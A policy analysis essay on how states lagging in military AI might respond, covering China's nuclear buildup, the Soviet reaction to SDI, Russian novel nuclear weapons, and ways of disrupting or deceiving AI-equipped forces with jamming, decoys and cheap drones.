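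The savings from AI design therefore matter least when an interceptor is in mass production, which is when Pimpale's argument depends on them most. By then most of the cost is in metal, propellant, electronics, factory space and assembly. Pimpale does not assume any progress in robotics and expects people to keep running the physical experiments. AI can help engineers choose which tests to run, but they still have to fire rocket motors and try to hit real targets in flight. A failed test may mean rebuilding hardware, and a shortage of rocket motors would delay production however good the software was.

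The number of interceptors needed matters as much as their price. If interceptors cost $100,000 each, firing four at a missile with one warhead would cost $400,000, and the leading state would spend less than its rival. If the missile released ten warheads, the leading state would need 40 interceptors, costing $4 million. The lagging state would then spend less, unless the extra warheads more than quadrupled the price of its missile. For the same reason, multiple warheads helped settle the Cold War argument over missile defence in the attacker's favour.

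Interceptors in orbit could avoid this problem by hitting a missile before it released its warheads. But even on Pimpale's most optimistic assumptions, a $20 billion constellation could stop only ten missiles fired together from one spot, or $2 billion per missile. This figure is somewhat unfair to the defense, because the same constellation could also engage missiles fired from other parts of the world. Still, the cost per missile stopped would have to be far lower to fall below the price of a $1 million missile, or even a $100 million one.

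Cheap interceptors are therefore the weakest part of the argument, and better surveillance threatens the lagging state's budget more. If each missile carries one warhead and costs $1 million, the imaginary state pays $10 million for every warhead that arrives when survival is 20 percent, and $40 million when it is 5 percent. The leader would need more weapons to destroy 400 lorries than 100, but watching them by satellite would cost little more if they were in the same region.

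Pimpale also holds the lagging state's costs constant, although a state only months behind could soon use similar AI in its own missile factories.

### China's buildup

China, for example, has expanded its arsenal from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 now, and has some 320 new silos. The US Department of Defense expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To meet that projection, China would have to add about 95 warheads a year, up from an average of 47 a year since 2019.

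The Pentagon's latest report found that China's warhead production had slowed. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Pentagon's projection seems simply to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. The Pentagon once extended it to 2035, which gave 1,500 warheads, but its last three reports omit that figure.

The record of American forecasts gives little reason to trust the figure for 2030. Earlier forecasts were often too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. Recent forecasts seem to have been too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous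 American estimate.

Even the current total of Chinese warheads is partly inferred. The Bulletin's researchers can match the Pentagon's count of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, many of which are probably still empty. Nearly all of China's warheads also seem to be stored away from their missiles. They would count as deployed in the survival formula only after China had moved them to the missiles, and an attacker might strike the storage sites first.

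### Why China is building

In *China's Nuclear Buildup* (China Leadership Monitor, December 2026), Hui Zhang attributes the expansion to a change of adversary rather than strategy. Drawing on Chinese sources, he argues that since the 1960s China's leaders have based the size and shape of the force on who they judge their main adversary to be. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union and came to consider it sufficient. A force meant to survive an American attack has to be larger, because it faces better sensors, more accurate weapons and missile defences.

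China's official explanation fits this reading. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* quotes China's November 2025 white paper as listing "missile penetration" and "survivability" among the capabilities China is improving. These correspond to the two percentages in the survival formula. A government would give a defensive reason whatever its motives, so the white paper shows only that the official explanation is consistent with this reading.

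The silos are harder to interpret. A missile in a silo can't move to avoid an attack, but 320 silos would use up many of an attacker's warheads. If the United States aimed two warheads at each silo, full or empty, it would need 640, more than a third of all the warheads it has deployed, and would have fewer left for mobile launchers.

Missiles in silos are the easiest part of a nuclear force for an enemy to target, which is a drawback in a crisis. In a simple algebraic model published by War on the Rocks, having enough weapons that can survive an attack removes the pressure to use the others before losing them. By that reasoning, China's silos would be less dangerous alongside a secure mobile force than alone.

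Fear of a smaller American attack may also have contributed to China's buildup. Hiim, Fravel and Trøan find in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* that China increasingly worries about limited American nuclear use in a war, because the regional balance of conventional forces has shifted and the United States has developed lower-yield weapons. In APLN's *China’s Silence on Nuclear Arms Buildup Fuels Speculation on Motives*, a Chinese author describes the worry that Washington might strike a few targets and threaten a much larger attack if Beijing retaliated, and that Beijing might have no way to respond with a similarly limited strike. This fear can be a reason to build small, accurate nuclear weapons as well as large ones. The Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking warheads with yields below ten kilotons.

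Tong Zhao, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts more weight on politics. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, he argues that Chinese leaders believed looking weak invited American assertiveness, and that they expanded the arsenal largely to undermine American confidence. On this view, more warheads are useful even if they don't improve China's ability to retaliate, because they may persuade Washington to treat China more cautiously.

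China's dealings with the United States lend Zhao's case some support. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Chinese officials increasingly want to stabilise the political relationship before they discuss nuclear issues. Zhao also told the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, for *Planurile nucleare ale Chinei pentru 2026*, that China's missiles, submarines and bombers together already give it a solid second-strike capability. If so, China must have some reason other than securing a second strike to keep building. However, Zhao's explanation doesn't easily account for why Beijing has barely acknowledged the new silos, the most striking evidence of its new strength.

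Many American officials suspect a more ambitious goal. In *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021), the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, predicted that China was on course to become a nuclear peer in quality and might match the United States in land-based strategic missiles by 2030. It thought such a force would give China options for "calibrated, offensive nuclear use". ExchangeMonitor's *US intelligence* (2026) relayed a CNN report that people familiar with American intelligence assessments believed China might be seeking "peer status".

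Even 1,500 warheads would be only about 40 percent of the present American stockpile, and the Bulletin's researchers find no evidence that the expansion will produce an equal arsenal. Asked about the discrepancy, Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere, then deputy head of US Strategic Command, said that it was not "purely a numbers game" and that readiness and posture mattered too. He is right that a state can coerce another without equal numbers. But if the claim would hold whatever the size of the arsenal, warhead totals are not evidence for it.

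Policy and practice are better evidence than warhead totals, and so far they point to continuity. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) reviews Chinese capabilities and writings. It was published by CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The review found that China still appears to follow its no-first-use policy in both doctrine and operations. But it warns that China's leaders might consider abandoning the policy, and that a stronger nuclear force would give them more freedom of action in a war over Taiwan.

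A nuclear force built for retaliation can also be used for coercion. Prawdzik (2023), in *Wargame Report*, describes two exercises about a war over Taiwan that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran in 2022. China's larger and more varied arsenal made its second strike more secure and let the teams playing China threaten or carry out limited nuclear attacks. The players were not Chinese leaders, so the games cannot establish what China intends, but they show why an American planner might worry even if Zhang is right about how the buildup began.

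Part of the disagreement is over the survival rate. If China mounted all 620 warheads, 20 percent survived, and half of those got through, 62 would arrive. With 5 percent survival, about 15 would. A planner who believes the higher rate will see further growth as excessive, while one who fears the lower rate may see it as prudent. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, thinks widening gaps in perception now shape the relationship between the two countries more than deliberate design does. Secrecy on both sides makes those gaps hard to close.

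The best-supported explanation is that China began its nuclear buildup mainly to protect its ability to retaliate, and that political ambition has probably made the buildup larger. The evidence that China plans to reach parity is much weaker.

### How much came before fear of AI

Xi Jinping began the buildup before the AI boom, and the dates suggest that AI has contributed little to it so far. Researchers had found all three of the new silo fields on satellite images by 2021. The Pentagon's estimate of the stockpile rose from the low 200s in its 2020 report to more than 400 in its 2022 report, and that rise accounts for about half of the total increase since 2020. ChatGPT, which set off the boom, was released at the end of 2022, and China must have already planned many of the warheads it completed in the next year or two. Production then slowed while AI was advancing fastest.

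The fears that Chinese researchers now attach to AI are older still. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Summary of Li Nie paper* (2019) describes two Chinese authors, Li and Nie, who were already worried in 2009 that American radar satellites would one day find and track mobile missiles. They considered a first strike "inconceivable" and were more afraid that Americans would feel strong enough to coerce China. They proposed fairly simple and cheap remedies. In a brief on missile defence, Wu (2015) wrote that even a small American system could neutralise China's deterrent, and that China worried about future defences because the United States refused to accept limits on them.

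AI makes these older dangers more plausible, so it may give China a reason to keep building after 2026. But China would struggle to offset a large AI breakthrough with warheads alone. If the share of its warheads that would survive an attack fell by three-quarters, as in the imaginary case, it would need about 2,480 warheads to retaliate as strongly as it can with 620 today.

In 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of separated plutonium for weapons. The Bulletin's researchers think this might be enough for about 1,000 warheads, and that China would have to produce more to build another 1,000 by 2035. By some estimates, two fast-breeder reactors in Fujian could supply over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. China says the reactors are civilian, and at the start of 2026 it was unclear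 whether the first one had begun to supply electricity.

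## Building weapons that go around the advantage

A lagging state may build a weapon that its rival's technology cannot easily reach, rather than add warheads. The best-documented case is the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile shield that President Reagan proposed on 23 March 1983. It was nicknamed Star Wars because many of its weapons, including lasers, would sit in orbit. The case is only an analogy, since neither SDI nor the Russian weapons that followed it involved AI. But the Soviet Union had to choose between matching a technological lead and offsetting it, and historians can now read some of the papers behind the decision.

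According to one popular account, SDI helped end the Cold War because the Soviet Union could not afford to keep up. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Podvig checked this account against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers cover the weapons ministries in unusual detail but probably reveal less about what the top leaders thought.

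### A slow first reaction

Soviet leaders denounced Reagan's plan within days, saying the United States wanted to weaken Soviet retaliation after an American first strike. American intelligence analysts reasoned similarly about Soviet defences. They thought Moscow would have little confidence in stopping a full American attack, but would value its defences against retaliation by American forces that a Soviet strike had already weakened.

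Behind the scenes, Soviet officials did very little. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons production, planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none of them concerned the American missile shield. This was partly understandable, because Washington did not formally set up the shield program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, until 1984.

The Soviet weapons ministries already had similar projects. Skif, an anti-satellite laser begun in 1976, had produced no hardware because no suitable laser existed for use in space. In 1984 its ministry ordered a demonstration spacecraft that would instead carry a laser from an aircraft programme. Podvig found nothing that directly ties this order to SDI, but he thinks the American plan made it easier to lobby for such projects. The government approved another weapon, an anti-satellite missile for the MiG-31 fighter,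 two weeks after the United States tested a similar missile that was not part of SDI.

The Military-Industrial Commission also asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess directed-energy weapons, which destroy targets with lasers or other beams. Soviet engineers had reason to be sceptical because they had abandoned their own missile-defence laser in 1978 after it performed poorly. Velikhov's group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000, which would leave the Soviet Union some 15 years to prepare.

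### Matching the American programme

The Soviet government began by copying the United States. On 15 July 1985 it approved two large research programmes, D-20 and SK-1000, and it turned to countermeasures only two years later.

| Programme | Approved | Approach | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | 1985 | Matching | Ground-based defences for Moscow, other key sites and missile silos |
| SK-1000 | 1985 | Mostly matching | Space-based defences, anti-satellite weapons, rockets and satellites |
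| Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") | 1987 | Offsetting | Missiles better able to survive an attack and get past a shield |
| Kontseptsiya-R ("concept R") | 1987 | Offsetting | Weapons against the shield's satellites, and better warning and tracking |

The 1985 decision required Soviet ministries to have the technology for a missile shield ready by 1995 in case the leadership decided to deploy one. Some of the ideas were exotic. One system in the D-20 program would have fired metal rods at warheads just above the silo they were about to hit, and the SK-1000 program included mines in space.

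SK-1000 also included nearly every Soviet space project of the time, such as the Buran shuttle, its heavy rocket, Energiya, and the Mir space station, which was not a response to SDI. Podvig thinks the ministries probably bundled such projects together to get more reliable funding. The Soviet response therefore looked about as large as the American programme on paper, but very little of it was new. The most expensive projects had begun years earlier, and most of the others never got beyond research, which is Podvig's main reason for doubting that SDI strained the Soviet economy. He judges the projects' scale by tests and hardware because Soviet figures for military spending are very unreliable.

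Some Soviet political and military leaders worried that new defences would be destabilising, but they had no alternative to the industry's plan. The ministries did not normally consider such worries when choosing what to develop. Restraint also became harder to argue for in Moscow because the United States was debating whether to abandon the limits of the SALT II arms treaty.

The Skif laser shows how quickly Soviet priorities changed. In 1985 the government ordered Skif's builders to fly a spacecraft in 1986, a year early, even if it was only a mock-up. By February 1987 officials had cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests, because the experiments could embarrass Soviet negotiators. The spacecraft took off on 15 May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Podvig suggests the failure probably saved the Soviet Union from a diplomatic setback. Work on the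 next spacecraft had stopped by September.

### The turn to countermeasures

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union offered deep cuts in its nuclear forces, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later, the Politburo asked the military and the ministries to speed up work on countermeasures.

Soviet engineers proposed ways to counter each layer of the shield. A missile is most exposed while its engines burn, so they proposed engines that would finish sooner, a coating to absorb heat, and a missile that would spin so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot. They also studied replacing the single second stage of a heavy missile with eight small ones, which would give the defence eight targets early in the flight. Decoys, manoeuvring warheads and gliders would make interception harder later in the flight. Kontseptsiya-R targeted the satellites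 that the shield needed to work.

According to Soviet estimates that Podvig cites, Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The second comparison makes the countermeasures look cheaper than they were, because SK-1000 included a space station and a shuttle. Both comparisons exclude Protivodeystviye, the half of the response that concerned missiles. They also cover only Soviet programmes, so they do not compare the cost of the countermeasures with that of the American shield. Better evidence that offsetting the shield was cheap is that most of the projects used proven technology.

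The Soviet Union did not carry out any of the Protivodeystviye measures. They were plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. Engineers could build them into the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s. The leadership knew it had affordable countermeasures, and this gave it enough confidence to negotiate. In 1987 it effectively stopped insisting on limits to SDI, and the two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Podvig does not credit SDI itself for this and thinks it made the negotiations harder.

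Industry lobbied for countermeasures, as it had for a Soviet shield. NPO Mashinostroyeniya was the only Soviet missile design bureau with no intercontinental missile in development. It proposed one called Albatros, which would carry a glider, and presented it as another way to defeat SDI. The government approved Albatros in February 1987 and cancelled it in September 1989, but the bureau kept the glider and flew it twice in 1990. When the Foreign Ministry tried to end an anti-satellite programme called IS-MU to help the negotiations, the programme's developers replied that the country might need it against SDI or as a bargaining chip. IS-MU entered service in April 1991 and lasted until August 1993.

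### Avangard

The Albatros glider eventually became Avangard. A rocket carries it up and releases it, and it glides through the upper atmosphere for most of its journey. An ordinary warhead coasts through space on a predictable arc, and American ground-based interceptors try to hit it there. Avangard flies below that zone and can turn. It also stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth for longer, so ground radars detect it later.

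Russia flew the glider again in February 2004, this time presenting it as an answer to the missile defences the United States was then deploying. Very few of the glider's tests worked, and Russia nearly closed the programme in about 2015, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Podvig* (2019). Podvig wrote on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2015), that none of the tests since 2013 seemed to have succeeded. Officials then declared a test on 26 December 2018 a success. They said it completed the test programme and Avangard would be ready for deployment in 2019, as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018) reported.

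Russia does not appear to have tested Avangard since. Podvig (2026), in *Attempted test launch, probably of Avangard, from Dombarovskiy*, infers from warnings to pilots and residents that Russia planned a launch for 3–5 September 2026 but called it off. He reasons that Moscow would have announced a success and would probably have withdrawn the warnings soon after a failure, but the warnings stayed in place until they expired. He admits the evidence is circumstantial.

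SIPRI counted 12 Avangards in service at the start of 2026, each with one warhead, according to RBC-Ukraine. Russia hardly needs them now, because its ordinary warheads could easily overwhelm today's small American missile defense. Avangard makes more sense as insurance against a much larger defense, such as Golden Dome might become.

### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. It is meant to fly too low for distant radars to detect and to have enough range to approach from a direction the defender is not watching. Defenses against ballistic missiles would be of little use against it. *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, says that work on the missile began after the United States announced in December 2001 that it was leaving the ABM Treaty.

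American intelligence and Western analysts counted at least 13 Burevestnik tests by 2019, of which only two were even partly successful, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*. That August, an explosion during a test on the White Sea killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen. American officials identified the weapon as Burevestnik, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*, though Russia never did. The United States and the Soviet Union had both worked on nuclear-powered missiles during the Cold War and given them up as too dangerous.

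In October 2025 Russia's chief of general staff, Valery Gerasimov, said that a Burevestnik missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the flight, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus. The figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner, so a fighter could catch the missile if defenders could locate it.

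Gerasimov also told Putin that testing was complete. Putin said in May 2026 that work on the missile was in its final stage, but in August two aircraft that record missile tests arrived on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. An analyst interviewed for The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) thought another launch might be coming. If the missile still needs tests, it is probably not ready for regular service.

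### Poseidon

Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo, about 24 metres long, that avoids missile defences by travelling underwater. Its purpose is to destroy coastal targets after a nuclear war has begun. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives its reported range as 10,000 kilometres and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres, a depth that could put it beyond the reach of many anti-submarine weapons. Its claimed speed ranges from 60 to 100 knots. At those speeds it would take two to four days to cover its full range, which makes it too slow for a surprise attack on missile silos.

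Russia has tested Poseidon for at least a decade, but the only detailed claim of success came in late October 2025, when Putin said that a submarine had launched the torpedo and that its reactor had run for a time. He did not claim that the torpedo had crossed an ocean.

The submarine Khabarovsk, which can reportedly carry six Poseidons, began sea trials on 17 August 2026, six years after it should have entered service. El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* reports that it must finish these trials before the navy can accept it. Russia has started building a second submarine of the class and plans a third. Experts told the Russian newspaper Izvestia that they expect the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

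### Attacking from orbit

An orbital bombardment weapon goes around a defence by arriving from an unexpected direction. A rocket puts the warhead into a low orbit, and a small engine brakes it over the target. This is called "fractional orbital bombardment" because the warhead usually comes down before completing one orbit. The Soviet Union deployed such a system from 1969 to 1983. It could attack the United States from the south, while the main American warning radars faced north.

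Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, may revive the idea. Portal Obronny's *RS-28 Sarmat. Rosja rozmieszcza międzykontynentalne rakiety balistyczne* puts its range at up to 18,000 kilometres and says that it can fly over the South Pole, which would complicate early warning. But to attack the United States that way, it would need far more range, since the route from the Sarmat base at Uzhur in Siberia over the South Pole to Florida is about 29,000 kilometres. Sarmat could cover that distance only by sending a lighter payload almost into orbit. After a failed launch in November 2025, Sarmat flew successfully on 12 May 2026, and Russia plans to have the first missiles ready for combat by the end of the year.

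The claims about China rest mostly on one flight. According to the US Department of Defense, China launched a glider on a fractional orbit on 27 July 2021, and it travelled about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes. American officials said it came close to its target. China's foreign ministry said that China had tested a reusable spacecraft, although it seemed to be describing a different launch earlier that month. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have 60 orbital bombardment weapons by 2035, but the agency's long-range forecasts of China's arsenal have been far too high before. The 2021 test shows that China has worked on the technology, but not that it has decided to deploy it.

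A flight of 100 minutes is also much longer than the half-hour an ordinary missile needs. Infrared satellites would probably detect the launch, but American officers might not know where the weapon was going until it began to descend, which could leave them very little warning of an attack.

### What the response achieves and what it costs

The Soviet case suggests that a state can preserve its ability to retaliate fairly cheaply, at least if it improves missiles it already planned to build. Burevestnik and Poseidon, by contrast, needed new reactors, special submarines and many years of testing, although Russia could already overwhelm the American shield with ordinary missiles. Focus reports that Patrycja Bazylczyk of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, believes Burevestnik's main purpose is to put psychological pressure on the West. That is plausible,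 but Russia may also sincerely fear a better shield in future.

A weapon can also outlast the threat that justified it, because a design bureau with a working prototype has good reason to look for another threat. The United States ended SDI in 1993 without ever putting a laser weapon into orbit. The Albatros glider, which was meant to defeat SDI, outlasted both the programme and the Soviet Union, and was later justified as a response to newer American defences.

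Such weapons make arms control harder because some of them do not fit existing treaty categories. The expired New START treaty limited intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. It covered Avangard, which rides on an intercontinental missile, but not a nuclear torpedo or a ground-launched cruise missile. Negotiators of a new treaty would have to define these weapons, count them and agree on what the United States should give up in return. The history also counts against building them, because countermeasures helped arms control in 1987, when they were mostly plans, but have complicated it once built.

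These weapons differ in how they affect a defender's warning of an attack. Avangard and orbital weapons can leave the defender less time to work out what is under attack. Burevestnik and Poseidon are too slow to destroy missiles in their silos before the defender can launch them, so on their own they add little to the fear of a disarming strike. But if they reached their targets undetected, the defender would have no warning.

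### Where the comparison with AI fails

A rival's AI would be much harder for a lagging state to study than SDI was for the Soviet Union. SDI was a single programme with its own office and budget. Its satellites and interceptors would have needed years of tests, many visible from abroad, and by 1987 Soviet analysts knew enough about the likely designs to estimate how well their countermeasures would work. The same AI model might help search satellite images, guide interceptors and look for submarines, and a software update could improve it without any outward sign.

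This makes AI harder to go around. Poseidon can bypass even a perfect missile shield, but it would still have to get past undersea sensors, which AI may also improve. A low-flying Burevestnik might likewise be easier to find if software could combine faint signals from many radars and satellites. Decoys could lose their value faster than they did in the 1980s if a defender can retrain its software after every test, though no software could distinguish a warhead from a decoy that matches it on every sensor.

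Such weapons can also take too long to develop. Avangard's planned deployment came more than 30 years after the approval of Albatros. The Soviet Union could wait for its next generation of missiles because Velikhov's group had told it that the main threat was at least 15 years away. Nobody can give a government a comparably reliable date for AI, and if Pimpale's estimate of two to five years is right, a lagging state would have far less time than the Soviet Union did.

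The comparison works better for hardware. Even a state with excellent AI would have to launch radar satellites and build interceptors, and its rival could count many of them and plan against them, much as Soviet engineers did. Similar lobbying is also likely. A design bureau with a missile to sell could present it as an answer to American AI, just as NPO Mashinostroyeniya presented Albatros as an answer to SDI. A project's start date is a simple check on such claims. Russia started building the Khabarovsk in 2014 and flew the glider behind Avangard in 1990, so if officials ever describe either weapon as a response to AI, they will be offering a later justification for a project already under way.

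## Countering AI-equipped forces without nuclear weapons

A lagging state can interfere directly with its rival's AI-equipped forces, often with equipment it already owns, rather than wait 30 years for a weapon like Avangard. Such forces depend on a chain of steps: sensors detect something, data links carry the report, computers combine it with other reports, a person or a program decides what to do, and a weapon reaches the target. Disrupting one of these steps can be enough to save the target.

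| Link | How a lagging state can interfere | How the leading state can adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Camouflage, decoys, attacks on radars and satellites | Use many cheap sensors of different kinds |
| Data links | Jamming, cutting cables | Add backup routes; let weapons finish an attack alone |
| Computing and data | Cyberattacks, false data, strikes on data centres | Spread out the computers; check data against independent sources |
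| Decision | Flood commanders with confusing reports | Train staff to work without AI |
| Weapons | Destroy them on the ground or overwhelm them with numbers | Disperse them and buy more |

Armies attacked all these links long before AI. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* finds that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of weakness, but interference can do more damage once commanders depend on the software. It considers people more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computers, because an enemy can trick them with false messages and they may lose skills as they hand tasks to machines.

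Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre describes a visit to Ukraine in 2024, when people still flew most drones on both sides remotely and a drone without its radio link was lost. One remedy is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), a US Army War College article, reports that Ukraine's Bumblebee drones, which can do this, had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. Jamming therefore encourages the other side to make its weapons more autonomous, which makes jamming less effective. But an autonomous drone has to recognise its target without human help, which makes decoys more useful against it.

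Feeding the software false information may do more harm than cutting it off, because commanders may not notice. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had combined secret signals intelligence with public sources, and the article uses the case to show the risk of doing so. An enemy could try to cause the same mistake.

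Cyberattacks on the computers themselves have a weaker record. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known operations have rarely achieved strategic effects, mainly because they need scarce experts. He expects AI to ease that shortage. That would help a lagging state, but would probably help a rival with better AI more.

### How AI can help the side that hides

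American officers have long hoped that better computers would make hiding impossible. In the 1990s one military leader predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal challenged this idea in War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019), and Geist developed the argument in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that AI can help forces hide at least as much as it helps their opponents find them.

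Part of his argument concerns the limits of computing. To follow vehicles, software must decide which sightings belong to the same vehicle. If satellites photograph ten identical lorries on three passes, there are about 13 trillion ways to join the sightings into ten tracks. Adding ten convincing decoys raises the number of possible combinations to about 6 × 10³⁶.

Software can rule out most of these combinations, such as those that would require a lorry to drive 200 kilometres in ten minutes. But combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method always finds the best answer quickly. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives this as a reason why more processing power cannot guarantee an answer in time.

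NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, and software often finds a good answer without finding the best one. A good answer may be enough for a general hunting tanks, but it is not enough for an attacker that must destroy nearly every nuclear launcher at once. More computing also cannot replace information that the sensors never collected, such as the position of a launcher inside a tunnel.

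Geist also argues that AI could make deception systematic. The deceiver has the advantage of knowing the truth, yet armies have used deception haphazardly. War on the Rocks compares British planners in the Second World War to students preparing a prank, although they persuaded Germany to expect the Allied landing near Calais instead of in Normandy. Commanders have also hesitated to commit troops and equipment to plans with uncertain results.

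Geist imagines a "fog-of-war machine" that would do this planning. It would direct decoys, time real movements for the gaps between satellite passes, produce fake radio traffic and sometimes reveal a real unit to add to the confusion. In a review of the book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) explains that Geist means a system of tools, including AI-generated deepfakes and radar deception, rather than a single device.

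In a hypothetical case, a state hides 50 nuclear launchers among 450 decoys, so an attacker that cannot tell them apart has 500 targets. If the attacker's software correctly dismisses nine in ten decoys, only the 50 launchers and 45 decoys remain as targets, and the decoys have lost most of their value. But if the software also mistakes 5 percent of the launchers for decoys, two or three launchers escape attack. The defender may therefore gain more by making real launchers look like decoys than by building better decoys.

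A lagging state cannot easily tell whether its deception works, because the rival keeps secret what its sensors can detect. The leading state can also build fog-of-war machines, probably better ones. Geist argues mainly from theory and past wars, so he shows that hiding can remain possible but cannot show who will win a particular contest.

### RAND's four competitions

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Zachary Burdette and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about hiding. They expect AI to improve finding, but sophisticated deception to offset much of the improvement. Geist is one of the study's seven authors, so it is not independent support for his view.

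Another competition is between quantity and quality. The study uses Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. As ScienceBlog describes it, the study imagines 300 advanced aircraft, each nine times as effective as a cheap one, fighting 950 cheap aircraft:

advanced force: 9 × 300² = 810,000

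cheap force: 1 × 950² = 902,500

Under the same equations, the cheap force wins with about 304 aircraft left. It could also cost less than the advanced force. The study estimates that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 cheap aircraft would cost as much as about 200 advanced ones.

The square law applies when every aircraft can find and shoot at the enemy, which lets a larger force concentrate its fire. If the aircraft met only in separate duels, strength would rise in proportion to numbers, and the side with cheap aircraft would need 2,700 of them to match the other side's 300. Stealth or jamming could make the battle more like a series of duels. Numbers therefore help most when the cheap aircraft can share information, but the enemy can target their data links.

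The third competition is over who makes decisions. The study favours mission command, in which senior officers set the goal and local units choose how to reach it, because front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not. This makes cutting communications links a less effective option for the lagging state, since units used to acting on their own can keep fighting without them.

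In cyber conflict, according to the study, AI should help defenders in the long term, partly by writing software with fewer flaws. Attackers will still get in sometimes, and the AI systems that defend a network become targets too.

RAND recommends that the American military itself invest more in mass and deception, according to the summary that Homeland Security News Wire reprinted. If it does, a lagging state cannot count on having the larger or better-hidden force, and the result would depend more on factories and training than on which side was behind in AI.

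### What cheap weapons have achieved

The 2026 war with Iran shows how much damage a weaker state without nuclear weapons can do to a force that uses AI. Iran was responding to an American and Israeli air campaign, not to AI itself, but the United States was using an AI system called Maven to help choose targets. Paul Scharre, in an August 2026 essay that the news site Arab48 published in Arabic, reports that the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Over 39 days, Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, or about 170 a day.

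Iran hit several American radars and destroyed an E-3 Sentry, a $300 million aircraft that carries a large radar to watch the sky. The United States has only 15 left. These strikes attacked the first link of the chain, but Iran destroyed the aircraft with missiles, not cheap drones. Iran also had to know where to aim. According to Arab48's introduction to the essay, two American satellite companies stopped publishing detailed images of the war zone at Washington's request, so a lagging state cannot rely on commercial images.

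Ruzic claims more broadly that constraints push armies towards more effective weapons. His main example is the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. It costs $30,000 to $35,000, while the artillery and air-defence vehicles it attacks often cost several million dollars. Open-source trackers counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024, and Russia claimed that 77.7 percent of them hit.

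The hit rate is Russia's own figure, and Ruzic acknowledges that secrecy prevents outsiders from verifying how often Lancets fail. At the claimed rate, each hit costs about $39,000 to $45,000. Even if only one Lancet in ten hit, each hit would cost $300,000 to $350,000, still far less than a vehicle worth $3 million. These figures leave out the cost of the drones that find the targets, and a hit does not always destroy the vehicle, but the Lancet was probably still a very good bargain.

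It is much less clear that constraint made it one. Ruzic says that shortages can also make weapons worse, and that the useful constraints are those that force an army to work quickly and cheaply. By that definition, a constraint that failed to help would not count against his argument. Russia also evaded some of its constraints by using smuggled Western parts in Lancets, including Nvidia computer modules. Ruzic writes that when sanctions did block parts, production suffered and quality fell.

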